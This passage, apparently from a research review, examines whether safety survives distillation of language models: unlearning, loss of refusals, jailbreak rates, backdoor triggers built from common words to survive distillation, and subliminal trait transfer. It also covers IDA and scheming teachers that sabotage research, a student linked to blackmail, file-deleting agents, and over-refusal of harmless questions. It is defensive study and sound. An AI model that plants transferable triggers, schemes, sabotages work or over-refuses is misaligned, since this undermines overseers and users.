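The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. A higher α made the student more resistant to relearning but also lengthened the repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with α, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

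At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining did and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data. However, the researchers measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. A teacher of the same size adds roughly a third to the compute per step, so the reduction in compute could be small or even disappear, though UNDO would still need far fewer labels.

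The results were weaker in a more realistic test, where the goal was to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B. UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between removing the knowledge and keeping general ability. The researchers had to keep α at 0.25, because at 0.6 the MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. They think the repair was too short, since it used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used to train the model. An AI company could run a longer repair, but the experiments don't show whether that would be enough.

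### Why the starting weights matter

Many sets of weights give nearly the same outputs on the distillation data, and training tends to find one close to the starting weights. If the student starts with a capability, the closest match may be a model that keeps the capability but doesn't show it, but if the student starts from random weights, nothing in training pushes it to develop a capability that the teacher never shows. Subliminal learning also depends on the starting weights, but there, starting from the same weights as the teacher lets the student acquire a trait that isn't mentioned in the data.

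A student's safety can also depend on its starting model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* trained students on a teacher's safety reasoning and found that their unsafe answers resembled the starting model more than their safe answers did, in both token probabilities and internal activations. The researchers then sampled eight answers to each prompt and kept the one whose activations were least like the starting model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but scores fell by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

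### Refusals that don't reach the student

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people who copy a model's capabilities may not copy its safety measures. The students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggest that this can happen even when the developer does the distilling. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that R1's training included a safety stage with 106,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained the students on about 800,000 of R1's outputs and documented no safety training for them.

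Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared distilled reasoning models, including students of R1, with ordinary chat models from the same families:

| Measure | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted adversarial prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Toxicity of answers to ordinary prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
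| Refused harmless questions about ethics | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Leaked private data after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |

The distilled models resisted fewer attacks and refused far more harmless questions, but they protected private data better. The two R1 students that Yamaguchi and colleagues examined started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which are not safety-trained chat models. These students mostly failed to acquire refusals, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation destroyed refusals the students already had.

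Whether the students refused could depend on the first sentence of their reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues started the Llama student's reasoning about identity theft with different sentences. The student refused in all 15 attempts when the sentence included "someone is asking me" how to do it, but nearly always helped when it began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it. The Qwen student responded similarly, so both had probably learned this association from R1.

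Distillation on harmless data can make a student refuse fewer harmful requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled chat models into smaller ones from the same family, using ordinary instructions. On the HarmBench benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B rose from 12% to 40%. Without the special markers that separate the user's text from the model's, the share rose only to 30%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers, with the markers but no teacher, raised it to 23%, so distillation isn't the only cause.

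Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the format of the student's text matters most, but their figures suggest that having the markers in both models matters more. When only one model had them, success rates rose by at most about two points.

Even training on refusals can make a student easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three chat models on answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to 28,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into helping with something harmful. On a separate set of such prompts, the success rate against o1-mini was 3.1%. Training raised the rate from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, but did not change it significantly for Llama. About a third of o1-mini's answers were borderline, such as careful discussions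 of a sensitive subject. Removing these from the training data reduced or reversed the harm. A small student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning the judgment that kept the teacher's answers safe.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that directly distilling R1's safe answers didn't make students safe. Filtering out five risky patterns of reasoning, such as a decision to refuse followed by a harmful answer, cut the success rate of attacks on one student from 45% to 21%.

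A student sometimes leaves behind only the unwanted part of a safety procedure. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher steered towards refusal refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its student, trained by on-policy distillation, became safer without refusing harmless requests too often.

### Which backdoors survive

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six Llama-2 teachers whose backdoors made them answer harmful requests. The teachers gave harmful answers to 10% to 93% of the requests containing the trigger, while the students did so for less than 6%. The trigger words were rare by design and appeared in only about 1% of the distillation prompts, so the students had almost no chance to learn the triggers' effect.

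The researchers then built a trigger from three words that were each common in the data but seldom appeared together. Each word alone makes the teacher slightly more likely to start the forbidden behavior, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn these small shifts. Up to about 60% of attacks using this trigger worked on students. The attacks transferred better when more training examples contained at least one of the words.

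This method needs the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing three common words, then distilled them on ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused:

| Student | Trained on teacher's text | Matched teacher's probabilities |
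|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Knowledge of a test passed through text much more easily. A Qwen teacher trained on school science questions wrote lists of numbers, and a smaller Qwen student trained on those lists improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on new science questions. A student of an ordinary teacher fell to 47.4%. The improvement is surprising because the teacher and student started from different weights. Gemma students gained almost nothing on the same questions, and most of the results come from a single training run.

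Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training a teacher on a test changes its outputs broadly, whereas a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. Refusals also depend on the input, so a student distilled on harmless requests is trained on few of them.

### Whether to align before distilling

Developers often distill a model first and then align it, meaning that they train it to behave as people prefer, because a small model is cheaper to train. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviors, and some of these may be desirable. Many alignment methods then make it hard to bring them back, because they penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model:

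adjusted reward = reward − β × log( new probability / reference probability )

Suppose the original model gives a desirable answer 1% of the time, and the distilled model gives it once in a million attempts. Raising that rate to 50% incurs a penalty of 3.9β for the original model and 13.1β for the distilled one. Reinforcement learning also can reward only answers that the model produces, and the distilled model would need about a million attempts to produce this one. In Cha and Cho's experiments with a family of small language models, those aligned after distillation earned less reward and showed the desired behavior less reliably than those aligned before it.

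Aligning the teacher before distillation is not enough, though. DeepSeek distilled R1 after its safety training, and the students still lacked much of the benefit. Alignment can also work after distillation. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), additional training made R1's students safer than the models they had started from, with no notable loss in reasoning. Models can usually produce a refusal easily, so Cha and Cho's argument probably applies more to behaviors that a distilled model almost never shows.

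### Matching the inside of the teacher

Another way to preserve a property is to train the student to match more than the teacher's outputs. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, ICLR 2026) trains the student so that its internal representations have the same structure as the teacher's. Pogoncheff and Beyeler mainly tested image classifiers on pictures unlike their training data. The method improved accuracy by up to 18% over the next best approach, even when the teacher was 25 times smaller than the student and had learned from simpler data. It also made language models safer when combined with preference training.

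Across more than 400 teacher-student pairs, three measurable properties of the teacher's representations explained up to 85% of the variation in how well robustness transferred. A developer could use these properties to choose a promising teacher before distilling. But a teacher that has undergone unlearning can still have the capability in its internal representations, so a student that matches those representations might inherit a capability that output distillation would not have transferred.

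## What do these findings mean for safety plans that rely on distillation?

Developers can't assume that a student is as safe as its teacher. Distillation passes on good dispositions as well as bad ones, but often only in part, so a plan that repeats it many times needs a way to restore what each round loses. Distillation might remove an unwanted trait, but the trait can survive even when the training data look clean. New methods can find or suppress some hidden traits, though researchers have tested them mostly on simple ones, such as a preference for owls.

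### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) while at OpenAI, as a way to train AI for tasks that are too hard for people to judge. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of the plan, uses a personal assistant as its example:

1. A person trains a model to do the job as they would do it.
2. The person then works with many copies of the model. One copy schedules meetings, another checks the budget, and the person combines the results. This is the amplification step. The team is slower and more expensive than a single copy, but it makes better decisions.
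3. A new model learns to produce the team's decisions directly. This is the distillation step.
4. The same person works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero's training follows the same loop as IDA, with tree search as the amplification step. But the rules of Go determine who has won, while IDA has no outside measure of success. IDA's standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits up questions and combines the results.

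*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested whether such a loop can work at all, using five small computing tasks. In one, the model saw a rule for reordering 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. A question about 64 applications can be split into two questions about 32.

A simple program stood in for the person, and a second model learned to imitate how the program split questions. The main model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The loop can therefore be stable without an outside measure of success. But these tasks had nothing to do with values, and Christiano and colleagues point out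 that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

### The premises and the objections

IDA produces a safe model only if three things are true:

- The amplified team is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the person wants.
- Distillation keeps it aligned.
- Errors don't build up over the rounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned the first premise in 2018. He argued that if a large group of good people each carried out one small step of a computer program by hand, and none of them understood the program, their goodness would do nothing to make its results good. Christiano replied that the plan doesn't assume that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He believed that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, so the aim is to start with weak agents that don't do that kind of optimization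 and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. He agreed that a team of aligned agents could still carry out harmful optimization, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would help settle the disagreement.

Yudkowsky's objection to the second premise was that imitation is never exact. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as that person, but harder to build than a model that surpasses them, just as a Go program indistinguishable from a particular master is harder to make than one that beats the master. Real students will therefore be imperfect, and the risk depends on how. A student that behaves like a slightly less intelligent version of the person is probably safe, but one whose answers merely look right to a human judge may have any flaw the judge can't see. For instance, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube while secretly sending phone signals, which checking the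 cube wouldn't reveal.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is unrealistic and said that IDA would need two further tools. One is informed oversight, in which a stronger overseer examines both the student's answer and how the student reached it. The other is training that targets a model's worst behavior instead of its average. With both tools, an imperfect student might often be incompetent without being harmful. He also said that if someone argued convincingly that either tool is impossible, the approach would probably be doomed.

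### Does distillation keep a model aligned?

Some of the evidence supports the second premise. Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher made students from three model families more careful, and misaligned Llama students became almost harmless when trained to match an aligned teacher's probabilities.

But good dispositions often transfer only partly. Tang and Yen's students differed less than their teachers did, and students of the safety-trained DeepSeek-R1 mostly failed to learn its refusals. A student can also pick up an attitude to harm that standard refusal tests don't detect, so the differences aren't limited to being slightly less capable, which was Yudkowsky's example of a safe imperfection.

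IDA has a further difficulty because the team sees its helpers' answers, while the student sees only the question. This resembles distillation from a teacher that has seen the solution, which can teach a student to check its work less. An IDA student might learn the team's confidence without learning the checks that justified it. Christiano and colleagues expect the student to solve problems differently from the team, since training discards how the team divided the work. An overseer who could read every question the team asked its helpers may therefore have no comparable record of how the student reached its answer.

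### How small losses compound

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose the first team is fully safe by some measure and each student keeps a fixed share of its teacher's score. In the last column, the person's participation also closes half of the gap to a fully safe score in every round, before the next distillation.

| Share kept in each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 50 rounds, with restoration |
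|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 98% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 90% |
| 88% | 28% | 0.2% | 79% |

The last row uses 88%, the largest share of the teachers' difference that Tang and Yen found in any pair of students, though they measured a single distillation and not a round of IDA. Even a 1% loss per round becomes serious without restoration, but the score levels off with it. IDA's safety therefore depends heavily on how much the amplification step can repair, which Christiano and colleagues didn't measure in their experiments.

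Rare failures can also build up. If a team's answer depends on ten smaller answers, and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 9.6%. Christiano raised this problem in 2016 and proposed reliability amplification, in which several copies of a model each suggest an action and then vote. If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority fails about 0.03% of the time.

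However, copies of the same student share the same weights, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. If an input makes each copy fail 90% of the time, taking a majority vote of three raises the failure rate to 97%. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, security amplification. Distillation can create them, since a student can inherit a behavior that appears only under certain conditions, such as answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name.

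Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, a post that invited criticism of IDA, lists errors that grow with amplification among the obstacles that might "totally kill" the approach. Best-of-N selection is an example, because repeated rounds multiply N, which makes answers that exploit the reward model more common.

### Distillation as a way to remove misalignment

A developer may instead want the student to differ from its teacher. In 2025, Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considered a company that suspects its powerful model of scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative). The company could train a weaker, trusted model on the powerful model's work.

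The student might learn the skills without the scheming because the company has more choice over the student's training data. Making the powerful model may have required reinforcement learning on tasks where it often cheated, and the cheating may have led to the scheming. Once the powerful model has the skills, the company can have it demonstrate them on other tasks and discard any examples that still contain cheating. Distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into the base model (the model before that training) also takes far less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning.

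Redwood Research rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising and describes three ways they could fail:

- Some of the teacher's bad work is too subtle for the filter, such as safety research that the teacher has deliberately sabotaged.
- The examples are all harmless, but they reveal enough about the teacher that the student develops similar internal structure and similar goals.
- The scheming has a different cause, and training any sufficiently capable model to perform well tends to produce it. This case may be close to hopeless.

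Subliminal learning makes the second failure more plausible, especially when the company distills into the teacher's own base model, because traits pass most easily between models with the same starting weights. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on number lists written by malicious Qwen teachers. The Qwen students gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, while the Llama and Gemma students did so less than 1% of the time. Starting the student from an unrelated model, or from random weights as in the unlearning experiments, should therefore be safer, but the company would lose much of the cost advantage, and traits could still pass through the meaning of ordinary answers.

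Redwood Research also suggests questioning the student during training. At first, the student is honest but too weak to recognize subtle sabotage in its training data. By the end, it may recognize the sabotage but have become a schemer that lies about it. In between, it might both recognize the sabotage and report it. The company could save the most suspicious examples for last to make this period easier to find.

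### Choosing the teacher and replacing answers

The simplest precaution is to test a teacher's dispositions, including on decisions unrelated to the distillation data, before using its answers. Tang and Yen found that changing the teacher had more reliable effects than masking words or paraphrasing. If only part of the data is suspect and developers know which prompts matter, the Gemini experiments suggest keeping those prompts and replacing the answers with another model's.

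Many developers can't fully examine the teacher because another company made it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. An unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Any company that trains on a closed model's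 answers can test how that model behaves but can't inspect its weights, its training data or any hidden instructions.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Most defenses against hidden traits work only if the developer knows which trait to look for, but two methods from autumn 2026 don't require this.

The first is STIFLE, from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. The teacher produces several datasets for different tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the same base model on each. Every task needs different skills, so most of the changes in the weights differ from one copy to another. A hidden trait should push all the copies in much the same direction. STIFLE therefore looks for a direction in which the average change is large compared with its variance. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

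| Direction in the weights | Changes in the three copies | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 2, 6, 10 | 6 | 10.7 | 0.56 |
| Trait | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |

The average change mostly reflects skill, but dividing it by the variance makes the trait stand out. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and observe how the model behaves. In the experiments, models with the change strongly exaggerated brought up the hidden favorite animal even when asked about something unrelated. Removing the right amount of the change eliminated the preference without harming task performance.

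The experiments used only animal preferences, one seven-billion-parameter model and the same trait prompt for every dataset. STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. It would probably miss a trait that appears in only some of the datasets. The paper argues that such traits are mostly harmless because students don't inherit them reliably, but a behavior with a rare trigger could be inconsistent and still dangerous. STIFLE may also fail if the trait is linked to a useful skill, as blackmail seems to be linked to roleplay in Gemini.

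The second method, SALVE, searches for a prompt that would explain the data. If a teacher wrote number lists under a hidden prompt, then on average no other prompt makes those lists more probable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves this for unfiltered data and describes an approximate search:

1. Training adjusts a "soft prompt", a block of numbers in place of a prompt's words, until the model predicts the data as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.
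2. The program asks the model to write out its prompt in words.
3. The program builds the written prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of the data.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Models chose that animal 88% of the time with the recovered prompts, 98% with the original prompts and 5% with the default one. Seven search methods that didn't use a soft prompt never named the animal. An earlier method that did use one succeeded in 17 runs, so the soft prompt seems to matter more than the sentence-by-sentence search.

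SALVE also found the animal in data that had almost no effect on Llama students. When the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to those students' prompts, or trained only the part of the model that represents input tokens, the preference did transfer. A harmless student is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is safe, because the same data may affect a student trained differently.

The method also worked on preference data that the researchers selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an auditing model could usually identify the trait. Prompts from randomly selected data almost never suggested either trait. But recovered prompts can include invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one sycophancy prompt, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest effect in a dataset.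 All the datasets were built to contain a hidden effect, so the method's value for ordinary distillation data is uncertain.

### Limiting a known trait during training

Once a developer knows the trait, they can try to keep the student from moving towards it. Liu and colleagues measure this movement with a fixed set of test answers. They combine the changes in those answers' log-probabilities into a single number, which is zero for the original model. They add a penalty during training only when this number leaves a narrow range.

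| Trait and model | Original model | Ordinary training | With limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers, Qwen | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Preference for owls, Qwen | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Preference for dogs, Qwen | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Preference for owls, Llama | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |

The limit hardly affected how well Qwen learned the number task, but it lowered Llama's accuracy in the animal experiments by about four percentage points. A general penalty on moving away from the original model reduced Qwen's malicious answers as much as the limit did, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

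A developer could use SALVE or STIFLE to identify a trait and then limit it this way, but the limit covers only the traits someone has chosen to measure. It might also stop working with longer training. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier method that blocked selected internal features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned later in training, apparently through a different mechanism.

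### Keeping the original safeguards

Distillation is not a good reason to remove a safeguard that the teacher had at run time, such as a checker that rejects harmful answers. Suppose a student gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the checker misses one harmful answer in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful answer gets through once in 10,000 attempts. If the checker always misses the kind of harm that the student produces, the rate stays at one in 1,000. A checker distilled from the same teacher could have this problem, so a checker built from a different model is safer.

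Developers should be more careful about keeping a safety prompt after distillation than about keeping a separate checker. Adding a prompt back after distilling it into a student can make the student worse, so developers should test the student with the safety prompt before deciding to keep the prompt.

### Testing the student

A teacher's safety results don't carry over to its student, so the developer has to test the student again. Each of the five tests of survival needs its own check:

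| Test | What to check | A case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Compare the student with one from an unmodified teacher | Two students became slightly more careful even after learning from a harm-accepting teacher |
| New inputs | Vary the prompts, and include some that resemble the training data | A model trained on insecure code looked safe until prompts asked for answers in a Python template |
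| Adjustment | Try settings that training didn't use | A video student worked at guidance scale 5 and failed at scale 1 |
| Further training | Repeat the tests after each stage, and try to retrain removed abilities | A student that showed no knowledge of Korean relearned it quickly |
| Unwanted changes | Look for the teacher's habits in unrelated tasks, and let agents act in a simulation | A student trained only on harmless plans still destroyed something in a third of episodes |

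The developer should run these tests on the exact model they plan to release, because repeated training runs can produce very different students, as they did with the file-deleting agents.

Rare failures also take many tests to rule out. If a student passes all 300 of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate on such inputs could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and even that many would miss a failure that occurs only with a trigger absent from the tests.
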